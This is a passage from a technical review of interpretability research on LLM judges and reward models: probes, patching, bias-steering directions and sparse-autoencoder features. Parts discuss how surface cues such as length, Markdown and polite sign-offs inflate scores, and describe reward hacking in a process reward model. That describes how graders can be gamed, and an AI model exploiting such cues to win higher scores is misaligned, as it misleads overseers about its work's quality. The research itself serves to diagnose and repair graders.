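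Researchers have also used interventions to find the sources of two biases. Removing a few attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, cut position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing heads selected on one benchmark cut the bias on others by 51%. Removing a direction for length changed the measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. A common shortcut for finding influential components, which adds up each one's direct contribution to the output, was a poor guide. Its ranking correlated at only 0.31 with the effects of removing components, because 82% of the effect passed through other components before reaching the output.

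Removing the length direction did not make the judges agree with human labels more often, which helps to explain the gap on LLMBar. If a quality signal had contributed to the verdict but length had outweighed it, removing length should have raised accuracy on adversarial pairs well above 50%. If the signal never reached the verdict, accuracy should have moved only to about 50%, close to where it started. The result fits the second explanation better, although removing the length direction may also have removed some information about quality.

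Most of these findings come only from LLM judges that compare two answers in words, including the 84.6%, the surface controls, the correlation with the surface-confound score and the two depths. For scalar reward models, Mukherjee and Sitaram report that readings from a middle layer correlated better with human labels than the final reward did (0.355 against 0.055), though some of that difference may come from picking the best of many layers. They also intervened on five reward models and found the attribution shortcut similarly unreliable, with a correlation of 0.32. We don't yet know whether a reward model that fails on conflict pairs also holds a signal for the better answer after controlling for surface features.

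### Earlier attempts to read ratings from activations

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same comparison twice, once ending with the statement that Choice 1 is better and once with the statement that Choice 2 is. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to cancel whatever the two prompts share. A supervised probe learns from labelled differences, while an unsupervised probe needs no labels and takes the direction along which the differences vary most.

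On MT-Bench, both kinds of probe beat prompting, with F1 scores of about 0.8 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). Across six other datasets and four model families, the unsupervised probes beat prompting in every case but one. They also worked well on tasks they were not fitted to. With Llama 3.1 70B, an unsupervised probe fitted to news summaries scored 0.99 at choosing the sensible ending for a short story.

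In their test on LLMBar, Maiya and colleagues trained probes only on ordinary pairs and tested them on the adversarial ones. The probes lost accuracy, but less than prompting did on all but one subset. The probes could not have learned from adversarial pairs that shorter answers or weaker writers win, so their advantage over prompting is better evidence than the 84.6% result that the activations hold information about whether an answer follows instructions.

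Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, studied judges that rate one answer at a time. Across ten ratings of the same answer, even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Ties were also common. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same rating in 42.5%.

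Probes raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks of paired answers from 74% to 78% for Qwen3 14B, and from 74% to about 80% for Phi-4. But Phi-4 also reached 80% without a probe when the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For Phi-4, the missing information was already in the output probabilities and was lost when the model had to output one whole number. On benchmarks that correlate single ratings with those of people or GPT-4, probes had lower correlations than ordinary ratings for both models (0.48 against 0.53 for Qwen3, and about 0.47 against 0.59 for Phi-4).

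In one of their training sets, which had no preference labels, they counted answers from strong models as good and answers from weak models as bad. For Qwen3 14B, the resulting probe was as accurate as one trained on preferences. A probe can evidently learn a great deal from the difference between strong and weak models, so authorship is a serious alternative explanation of the LLMBar result.

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on small models to predict the scores that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, gave to solutions in mathematics and science. Qwen3-1.7B had an F1 of 51 out of 100 when prompted to judge whether solutions in the MATH benchmark were logical, and 84 with a probe. Calling every solution bad would score about 45. The researchers suggest that evaluating an answer takes less capacity than writing one, so a small model may contain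 the information needed for a judgment that it can't express in its output.

However, the labels came from DeepSeek-V3, so the probes recovered information about another model's ratings, including any mistakes in them. The probes also transferred badly between datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe for the same property had an F1 of 73 when trained on GSM8K but 27 when trained on MATH.

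### How much of the work does the probe do?

A preference probe, like the head of a reward model, is a weighted sum of activations whose weights are fitted to labelled pairs. Researchers who fit one to a judge are in effect training a small reward model on top of a frozen language model. The 84.6% therefore measures how good a reward model they can build from the judge's activations and LLMBar's labels. The judge itself may not have already combined those activations into an assessment of quality.

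The probe's fitted weights could produce its accuracy by combining many weak features. Suppose that each of 48 features points to the better answer in only 53.5% of pairs, and that their errors are independent. Each feature alone would be too weak to count as a detector of quality, but a majority vote of all 48 would be right in about 69% of pairs, which matches the accuracy of the surface-controlled probe. The probe would have learned from the labels which way to count each feature, and the judge itself might never combine them. The control with shuffled labels doesn't rule this out, because no way of counting the features predicts random labels.

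Mukherjee and Sitaram report that a probe's weights mostly don't work on other benchmarks, which suggests that the probe has not found a single state for quality. Moving a probe from LLMBar to RewardBench 2 lowered its performance by 29 points, and probes tested on a benchmark left out of their training beat the judge's verdict on only one of eight benchmarks. A version that pooled several datasets did gain 3 points on data it had not seen. Probes transferred better between judges than between benchmarks. On LLMBar, a probe trained on other judges' activations beat the verdict of a judge not used in its training in 78% of cases, with an average gain of 8 points.

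The unsupervised probes are harder to dismiss in this way, because they get their direction from the activations, not labels. Deciding which end of the direction means "better" takes very little outside information. At least in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, something that correlates with the better choice seems to be a prominent feature of the activations across quite different tasks.

### Does unused information count as representation?

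The judges may still not use that feature. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim that the information is decodable and that some components influence the verdict. They do not claim that the judge used the information, and they avoid saying that a judge "knows" the better answer.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the judges use the probe's direction by removing it from the final token's activations at every layer while the model judged MT-Bench pairs. F1 changed by at most 0.03. They count this as evidence against the judges using the feature, but offer two other explanations. Several directions may carry the same information, so removing one makes no difference. Or the probe may have found a feature for agreeing with a choice already in the prompt, since its training prompts ended with a choice, whereas a judge has to make one.

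On a consumer-based theory such as Millikan's, the results support a limited conclusion:

1. A state represents quality only if some part of the system has used states of that kind, and succeeded because they matched quality.
2. The probing experiments do not show that any part of the judge has used the state in this way.
3. So they do not show that the judge represents quality.

The first premise doesn't require a state to be used every time. A memory of your old school can represent the school even if you never recall it, because the system that stores memories has supplied others when you needed them. Likewise, a judge's state could represent quality even in pairs where length decides the verdict, as long as the network uses that state elsewhere, perhaps when writing. A language model that follows instructions has to keep track of what they ask for, and the state that does this may guide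 the answers it writes without affecting its verdicts on other answers. Removing the state while the model is judging would not reveal that use.

Some of the researchers whom Baker and colleagues describe hold the opposing view, that usable information is enough for representation. One argument for this view is that the difference between unused and used information may be very small. When Zeng and colleagues added some general rules to the prompt, including one that prioritizes whether an answer carries out the instruction, GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. Its weights had not changed, so it would be odd to say that GPT-4 had only then gained the ability to represent which answer followed the instruction. A defender of the consumer view can agree, and say that the rules led GPT-4 to use a state that it already used elsewhere.

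A second argument is that people can use the information whether or not the judge does. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled LLMBar pairs once with a judge's verdicts and once with a probe of its activations, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels. On 80 held-out pairs, the policy trained on the verdicts agreed with human labels 46.3% of the time, and the one trained on the probe's choices agreed 78.7% of the time. Training on human labels gave 82.5%. But the probe adapted to the judge without the judge adapting to it, so on Millikan's theory the activations are a cue for the probe, just as a beaver's tail splash is a cue for a fox hunting it.

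The main problem with the usable-information view is that it counts too much as representation and gives no clear account of error. A simple readout can also extract an answer's length, and perhaps which model wrote it. When a probe picks the wrong answer, the fault may lie in the activations or in the weights the researcher fitted, and the view gives no reason to call it the judge's mistake. A developer who only wants better labels can ignore whether the state a probe reads affects the verdict, but one who wants to repair the judge needs to know. A state that already affects the verdict may only need more weight, while an idle one first has to be connected.

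## Which parts of a grader determine its score?

To repair a grader, a developer needs to know which components produce its scores. In a reward model, these seem easy to identify because the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, which are themselves a sum of the outputs of all the earlier components.

### Splitting a reward into contributions

Nearly all current graders are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two components. The attention component consists of the attention heads already mentioned, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position in the text separately. Both add their output to the activations they receive. After 32 layers, the activations at the final token are therefore

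h = e + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₃₁ + m₃₁

where e is the token's starting activations, and a and m are the outputs of the attention component and the MLP in each layer. In the *reward-lens* library, Nadaf puts this sum into the formula for the reward head, r = w·h + b, and gets

r = w·e + w·a₀ + w·m₀ + … + w·a₃₁ + w·m₃₁ + b

Each term is one component's contribution, measured in units of reward. The 65 contributions and the constant b add up exactly to the score. (Real models also rescale h just before the head. The split remains exact if w includes the rescaling for the answer in question.)

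A large contribution doesn't show that a component caused the score, because components also act through the ones that come after them. Suppose a small grader has an early detector that writes a 1 for correct answers into an activation the head doesn't use. A late component reads that activation and adds 2.02 to the score. A backup component after it adds the 2.02 if the late component hasn't. The last column of the table shows how a correct answer's score changes when a researcher patches in each component's output for a wrong answer.

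| Component | Contribution to the score | Change in score after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Early detector | 0 | −2.02 |
| Late component | 2.02 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 |

The whole score depends on the detector, although the detector adds nothing to it directly. The late component contributes the whole score, but patching it has no effect because the backup supplies the missing 2.02.

### Contributions and causes in two reward models

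Nadaf compared contributions with patching effects in Skywork and ArmoRM, the two 8-billion-parameter reward models described earlier. The contributions came almost entirely from the end of the network. The MLP in layer 31, the last one, was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety or correctness. In Skywork, the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer reached half its final size only 90% of the way through the layers. (In ArmoRM it did so between 64% and 78% of the way through.)

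Patching pointed to different components. On a helpfulness pair in Skywork, the largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 and the attention component in layer 0. On a correctness pair, they came from the attention components in layers 11, 9 and 14. The table gives the rank correlation, across all 64 components, between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect.

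| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each of these correlations comes from a single preference pair, probably because patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair. Three pairs are enough to show that components' contributions can poorly predict their causal effects, but not that the correlation is usually negative. It was weakly positive in the five reward models that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested.

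Nadaf attributes the small effects of patching the late MLPs to redundancy, as in the small grader above. Redundancy can't fully explain the result for layer 31, because only the rescaling and the head come after its MLP. Patching that MLP should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers' scores. Perhaps it adds about the same amount to both, which would make it important for the score but irrelevant to the verdict. Or the patch may have missed the final token, which could happen when two answers differ in length.

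The contributions are also little evidence that any component specialises in one kind of quality. In Skywork, the ten largest contributors were nearly the same for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, with an average overlap of 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. In ArmoRM, which has separate objectives, the overlap was lower, between 0.43 and 0.67. However, a whole layer component is a coarse unit, so one MLP could handle several properties in different directions of its output.

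### Does a reward model value agreement over helpfulness?

Nadaf derived a direction for each concept, such as confidence, from the difference in activations between pairs of texts that contrast in that concept. The cosine between this direction and the head's weights w measures their alignment, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Nadaf also added multiples of each direction to the activations and recorded how much the reward rose per unit added.

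| Concept | Cosine with w, Skywork | Reward per unit added, Skywork | Cosine with w, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 |

In the Skywork columns, confidence and hedging both have positive cosines, although they are near opposites. These alignments are not due to chance, since random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016 in size. The six directions probably share a component, perhaps because of how the contrasting texts were written, and that component could account for most of each cosine. If so, the difference between 0.340 for agreement and 0.290 for helpfulness is very weak evidence that the model rewards agreeing with the user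 more than helping them.

The effects on the reward add little evidence, because each is 2.8 to 3.0 times the corresponding cosine. We would expect a nearly constant ratio from steering close to the head, where the change in score is proportional to w·v. Nadaf's sycophancy test also points the other way, since Skywork scored sycophantic answers much lower. That test had only two pairs, and the tests for other biases had one to three.

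Even if the agreement direction captured only agreement, its cosine with w would not be enough to determine how much it influences the ranking of answers. That influence also depends on how much real answers vary along the direction. If answers varied twice as much in helpfulness as in agreement, helpfulness would have more influence despite its smaller cosine. The table is more useful as a list of candidates to test. For example, a developer could remove the agreement direction from w and check on new pairs whether the model still favours answers that agree with the user.

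### Directions that lower a judge's scores

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for the causes of bias in LLM judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and altered the answers with seven types of cue, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. Some cues were notes, for example that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, or that it was raw, unchecked AI output. Others changed the length or tone, or marked claims as lacking citations.

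Unfavourable cues lowered all seven judges' scores more than favourable cues raised them. The average drop was 0.85 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. The note about dissatisfied reviewers had the largest effect, lowering Llama's average from 5.84 to 4.28. Even a note that most reviewers liked the answer lowered that average, to 5.38.

These drops count as bias only if the cues are irrelevant to quality. Human raters compared original and altered answers for six of the seven cue types and found them about equally good, with average ratings between 2.94 and 3.04, where 3 meant no difference. However, the published prompt templates have a place for only the answer, not the question. If the judge was not given the question, a statement that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful would have been some reason to lower the score.

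The researchers then analysed the activations of three of the judges. They selected the altered answers whose scores had fallen by at least two points and, at each layer, subtracted the final-token activations for the original answer from those for the altered one. They estimated the bias direction by taking a typical difference, such as the geometric median. They also estimated it with a linear classifier trained to separate the original answers from the altered ones whose activations were furthest from those of the originals. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of estimate was 0.55 to 0.65, far above chance.

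Adding a bias direction at one layer lowered the scores of unaltered answers, and subtracting it raised the scores of altered ones. The table gives the shifts for Llama-3.1-8B as Wasserstein distances, the average number of points scores have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.

| Cue | Shift from adding its direction | Shift from another cue's direction | Shift from a random direction | Share of the bias removed by subtracting |
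|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disliked it | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Claims lack citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Unreviewed AI output | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 52% |

The random directions had the same length as the bias directions, so length does not explain the effect. But the bias directions might still represent "give a low score" in general, because the researchers fitted them to answers whose scores had fallen. For the note about reviewers, they also intervened at layer 31 of a 32-layer model, where a change acts almost directly on the number the judge writes. To test whether the directions were general, they swapped in another cue's direction. The swapped directions had well over twice the effect of random ones but at most half the effect of the cue's own direction, so part of what each direction captures is probably general and the rest seems specific to the cue.

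Xu and colleagues claim only that the directions are a "sufficient interventional handle" on biased scoring. Adding the direction lowers scores, but a real note about reviewers may lower them through a different mechanism. The researchers say that tracing the effect along particular paths through the network would be a separate test.

They also used the directions to predict which altered answers would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, a simple linear predictor based on each layer's activation along the bias directions had an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random answer that lost at least one point above a random answer that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.) A language model that read the text but wasn't trained for the task reached about 0.63. This is good evidence that the directions are relevant outside the data used to find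 them. But the new benchmarks used the same types of cue, and some cues lower scores far more than others, so a predictor that merely recognised the note about reviewers would already do better than chance.

### A shared evaluator?

A judge can give inconsistent verdicts when only the format of its output changes. In one example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers propose that a "latent evaluator" in the middle and late layers forms a judgment, and that separate components then convert it into a number or a word.

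They studied five open models on five tasks: grammar, logical entailment, sentence similarity, the positivity of restaurant and business reviews, and answers from RewardBench. For each task they paired texts of the same token length, one deserving a high rating and the other a low rating. To find the connections that mattered, they multiplied the difference between the sending component's activations for the two texts by the gradient of the rating at the receiving component. They did this for a rating format and a yes-or-no format, and defined the latent evaluator as the part both formats shared.

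Few connections were needed to reproduce the ratings. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, the researchers recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between two texts by starting from the activations for one and restoring at most 200 connections to their values for the other. For comparison, Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task. Restoring random connections recovered almost none of the difference.

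The evidence that the same evaluator produces both numeric ratings and yes-or-no verdicts is less consistent. Feldhus and colleagues copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that called for a 5 into a yes-or-no prompt that called for "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the verdict to the positive label in at least 99% of pairs for entailment, similarity and RewardBench. In the other four models, it changed at most 4.2% of entailment verdicts and between 5% and 41% of RewardBench verdicts. The researchers think the components that produce the output in these models fail to respond to the copied pattern, but they acknowledge that the pattern itself may be specific to a format.

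Their steering experiments make that second explanation more plausible. A direction taken from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average entailment rating from 2.75 to 4.94 out of 5, so it works across very different tasks. But a direction taken from yes-or-no verdicts on similarity did not raise similarity ratings, although the task was the same. A direction that means "write a high number" would produce both results. Steering also reduced the standard deviation of the ratings from 1.53 to only 0.05, so it overrode the model's assessment of the text.

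The choice of tasks is also a reason not to call the evaluator a representation of quality. A well-written review of a terrible restaurant should get a low rating for positivity, and a grammatical sentence can be false. The tasks all require placing a text on whatever scale the prompt asks about. That may be a real intermediate step in judging, and a grader could use it to report a correct assessment or a mistaken one. On RewardBench, readings from one component of the evaluator had rank correlations with human labels of 0.30 to 0.54, depending on the model, compared with 0.28 to 0.52 for the judges' written ratings. The evaluator therefore seems to contain roughly the judgment that the model already expresses.

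### Do interventions push activations outside their normal range?

An intervention can change a score by putting a network into a state that no real text would produce. Such a change is poor evidence of how the network scores ordinary answers. This is an obvious risk with strong steering, but it also applies to patching, even though each copied value comes from a real input.

Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. A researcher patches one of them, turning the state (1, 1) into (1, −1). Both values are common individually, but they almost never occur together. The Mahalanobis distance measures this by counting standard deviations from the average while allowing for correlations. For two such activations x and y, it is

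D = √[(x² − 2·0.9·x·y + y²)/(1 − 0.9²)]

which gives 1.0 for (1, 1) and 4.5 for (1, −1). Nadaf's library can run this check on patched activations. It treats a patch as most suspect when the distance and the effect on the score are both large.

The early-layer results in Skywork look suspect for this reason. Replacing every component's output with its output for the other answer would change the score by the gap between the two answers' scores, which averages 6.4 points on helpfulness pairs. Replacing only the output of the MLP in layer 0 changed it by 30.31 points. This MLP works on individual tokens, so the replacement probably combined the words of one answer with the context of another. The large effect may only show that the score depends on the text being readable.

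Feldhus and colleagues' experiment, which set the evaluator's components to zero, has a similar problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 48%, while zeroing the same number of random components lowered it to 20%. They conclude that the evaluator is fairly separate from the model's knowledge. But the evaluator lies mostly in the middle and late layers, and the random sets could include early components that everything later depends on. Drawing the random components from the same layers as the evaluator would be a fairer control. Their steering also went beyond natural values, since most of the reported ratings come from adding twice the average difference between high-rated and low-rated texts.

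In the study of unfair judges, the researchers steered as strongly as two limits allowed. At least 93% of the outputs had to be valid scores, and the ranking of answers had to stay at least as close to the original as it did when the cue was added to the text. A judge can meet both limits and still be in an abnormal internal state. The random directions are also only a partial check, because a push of the same length can be many more standard deviations in one direction than in another. A better check would be whether steering on a clean answer moves the judge's internal state to where it lies for answers with the real cue.

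This objection doesn't apply to the predictions on new benchmarks, because they involve no intervention. The two kinds of evidence for the bias directions therefore have different weaknesses. The predictions show that natural activations along these directions correlate with lower scores, and the steering shows that changing those activations can lower scores.

### Why biases are easier to locate than quality

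There is no equally good evidence for a component that represents quality. One reason is that a bias cue is easier to isolate than quality. Researchers can add the note about dissatisfied reviewers without changing a word of the answer, so any difference in activations must come from the note. Making an answer more helpful requires changing what it says, and usually its wording, detail and structure too. Feldhus and colleagues paired texts with the same number of tokens, which rules out length as an explanation, but the texts could still differ in many other ways.

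It is also easier to show that a direction can cause bias than to show that it represents quality. To demonstrate bias, researchers only need to show that the direction moves the score when quality stays the same. A quality direction has to move the score by the right amount for the right answers, and researchers need an independent standard to determine which answers those are. So the fact that no one has identified a quality component is weak evidence that graders don't have one.

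Arithmetic is a good place to look for a correctness direction, because changing one digit can make a solution wrong without affecting its style. Researchers could fit the direction to pairs of correct and altered solutions, then test it on problems in code or history. Subtracting it should lower the scores of correct answers, whether short or long, without changing how length and tone affect the score. A developer needs this result as well as the bias directions, because removing a bias, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did with length, can help only if the score also depends on something better.

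## Do the features inside reward models stand for quality or for its signs?

A researcher looking for a quality direction must first decide which answers count as good. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, learns its features without labels. The researcher must then work out what the features respond to and whether any of them tracks quality.

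### A reward as a sum of features

Suppose that an SAE reads the final activations h of a reward model. It approximates them as ĥ = f₁D₁ + f₂D₂ + … + d, where f₁ is how active the first feature is, D₁ is that feature's direction, and d is a constant. Putting this into the formula for the head, r = w·h + b, gives

r = f₁(w·D₁) + f₂(w·D₂) + … + w·d + b + w·(h − ĥ)

Each feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight, such as w·D₁. The last term is the part of the reward that the SAE does not capture.

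Zhang and colleagues removed the last term by building the SAE into the reward model, which they call SARM. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text, and discarded the layers above it. They added a head that computes the reward directly from the features, and trained the head and the lower layers on 80,000 preference pairs while keeping the SAE fixed. The reward is exactly f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, with one learned weight per feature. The larger version has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active at once.

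The table uses three of SARM's published weights and GPT-4o's labels for the features, but the activations are invented. It compares two answers to the same sum. The first is correct and stops at the result, while the second is wrong and ends by offering further help.

| Feature label | Weight | Activation, correct answer | Contribution | Activation, wrong answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
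| Numerical calculations | 0.000351 | 3,000 | 1.05 | 3,000 | 1.05 |
| Guidance and support | 0.000360 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.36 |
| Ethical considerations | 0.000706 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0.35 |
| Reward | | | 1.05 | | 1.77 |

The wrong answer scores higher because of two features labeled as support and ethics. The model has rewarded those qualities if the labels are right, but the features may instead respond to the polite last sentence, which is a surface cue.

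### How features get their labels

GPT-4o labelled SARM's features by reading sentences that activated them. Of the three published examples for the feature labelled "guidance and support", two are friendly sign-offs and one is advice about writing a story. One of the three for "ethical considerations" invites the user to ask more questions. SARM computes the reward from the last token of the answer, so a polite last sentence could easily affect it.

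The examples for the "numerical calculations" feature include two answers, 2,496 and 2,508 joules, to what seems to be the same problem about heating water. If the problem had 50 grams of water warming by 12 degrees, 2,508 is right (50 × 4.18 × 12) and 2,496 is wrong. So the feature probably marks a finished calculation, correct or not.

Reading the examples that activate a feature most strongly can't rule out this kind of mistake. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers are helpful, and that 300 of the helpful answers and 20 of the unhelpful ones end with a polite offer. A feature that responds only to the offer is active on 320 answers, of which 94% are helpful. Anyone who reads those answers will be tempted to call the feature "helpful", and won't see the 300 helpful answers that didn't activate it.

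Adding or deleting the polite sentence would separate the two readings:

| Answer | Activation if the feature follows helpfulness | Activation if it follows politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, with the offer | high | high |
| Helpful, offer deleted | high | low |
| Unhelpful, without the offer | low | low |
| Unhelpful, offer added | low | high |

The researcher would also have to set the feature to zero and see whether the scores change, since a feature can correlate with politeness without affecting the reward.

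Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *SteerRM*. They had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs of mathematics and code answers. The accuracy of a Skywork reward model fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, or by nine pairs. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed only in politeness, found the SAE features that changed most consistently between them, and set those features to zero. Accuracy rose to 66.0%. This is fair evidence that the phrases affected the score through those features, although the researchers don't report how the same change affects the unaltered pairs.

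Labelling features by contrast, as in this experiment, is more reliable than labelling them from examples. Sun and colleagues used the same method to find features for Markdown, the markup that produces bold text, headings and lists. GPT-4o-mini had described one of these features as sections that highlight key features of items, but it is active on the double asterisks that mark bold text. It had described two others as terms about installing software and references to programming functions, but they also respond to markup. These descriptions gave the usual topic of the texts where the markup appears.

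### Safety or refusal?

A contrast can also mislead when the two groups of answers differ in more than one way. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about safety. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each model's activations and gave every feature the score

s = (h⁺ − h⁻)/(h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

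where h⁺ and h⁻ are its total activation on preferred and rejected answers, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that got the top rating.

In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people more than 80% of the time. But people and GPT-4o read the same examples, so they could agree that a feature concerns safety without noticing that it responds to something narrower.

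One published feature is labelled "refusal to provide illegal guidance". It is more active in an answer that refuses to help rig online opinion polls than in one that gives instructions. It is also more active in a refusal to help turn a copyrighted cartoon into an animated GIF for personal use, although raters preferred the answer that helped. Two pairs are too few to show what the feature responds to in general. But the second is a conflict pair in which refusing is the worse answer, and a feature that represented safe behaviour should not have been more active in that refusal.

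Shi and colleagues class another feature as unsafe because it is more active in rejected answers, but GPT-4o describes it as promoting respect and consent. In one example, the rejected answer apologises and declines to explain a move in a video game. Perhaps the feature marks excessive caution, which raters dislike, but neither the "unsafe" label nor GPT-4o's description reflects that.

### Does changing the feature change the score?

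In SARM, changing a feature's weight changes the reward wherever the feature is active, because the reward is computed by multiplying features by their weights. Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, rewards for the preferred answers to safety questions rose clearly, while rewards for all other answers hardly changed. This shows that the feature is active mainly on those preferred answers. Many of them are probably refusals, so a feature that detects refusals could give the same result.

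Shi and colleagues changed the training data instead. They used the 32 features to rank the preference pairs, reversed the labels on the top 5%, and trained new reward models. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 5% at random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 5% by GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9% | 76.8% |
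| 5% by reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| 5% by the 32 features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features pick out the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety far better than GPT-4o-mini's scores do, but they could do this without representing safety. Reversing the labels on clear refusals of dangerous requests would teach a new model to prefer dangerous answers, whether the features found those pairs through their safety or their wording. The experiment also doesn't show that the original model's scores depend on the features. When the researchers instead removed the 4% of pairs that the features ranked lowest, safety accuracy rose by only about two points.

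In a small direct test, multiplying one feature's activation by five raised the scores of preferred answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The feature affects the score and is active mostly in safety questions, but its description begins with refusals, and the researchers didn't test whether it raises the score of an answer that refuses a harmless request.

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for features behind reward hacking, in which an answer gets a high score without being better. They studied a process reward model, which scores each step of a mathematical solution. The model gave one step a score of 0.973 even though it required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. The researchers trained an SAE for each layer, labelled steps by hand as "hacking" or normal, and used t-tests to find features whose activations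 differed between the two groups.

Song and colleagues correct a step's score by averaging its scores with the feature on and off. Suppose the impossible step, which scores 0.973 with the feature on, would score 0.35 with it off. With equal weights, its adjusted score is (0.973 + 0.35)/2, or 0.66. A sound step that scores 0.60 without the feature and would score 0.90 with it gets 0.75, so it now ranks above the impossible step. Song and colleagues report that this correction improves final accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, while changing random features has little effect.

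The t-test doesn't separate features that caused a high score from features that detected the error. Hacking steps are wrong by definition, so if the normal steps are mostly right, a feature that responds to mistakes will also differ between the groups. Such a feature would be a good candidate for representing incorrectness, and averaging it out would make the grader worse. Measuring each feature's effect on the score can distinguish the two, since an active error detector should lower the score and a misleading feature should raise it.

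### Removing format features

The main experiment in *SteerRM* tests features on conflict pairs. Sun and colleagues used 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown and one in plain text. They ranked features by how much more active each was on the Markdown version, and how consistently. For each of six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, they set the top ten features to zero.

They measured accuracy on RM-Bench. The correct answer has better formatting in the Easy pairs, the wrong answer has better formatting in the Hard pairs, and both answers have the same formatting in the Normal pairs. The last two columns of the table show the estimate used earlier for RewardBench, applied here to the Easy and Hard pairs, where a is the weight of quality and b is the weight of style.

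| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Quality (a) | Style (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 1.09 → 0.69 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 1.04 → 0.63 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.75 → 0.42 |
| RewardBench 2, base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.87 → 0.65 |
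| RewardBench 2, instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 1.01 → 0.96 | 1.26 → 0.95 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 0.88 → 0.81 | 1.55 → 1.04 |

By this estimate, the intervention reduces the weight on style by about a third and the weight on quality by 7%. This is the best evidence so far that particular features respond to a cue and carry its influence into the score. About two thirds of style's influence remains, perhaps because style on RM-Bench includes more than Markdown, or because other features also carry the influence of formatting.

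The features are less specific to formatting than these results suggest. When the researchers applied the ten features found in Skywork to Tulu 3, its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard pairs but fell from 73.8% to 63.4% on Normal pairs. Both answers in a Normal pair have the same formatting, so the features must also have carried something that Tulu 3 used to find the better answer. For instance, a bulleted list may make missing steps easier to spot.

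### Stable features

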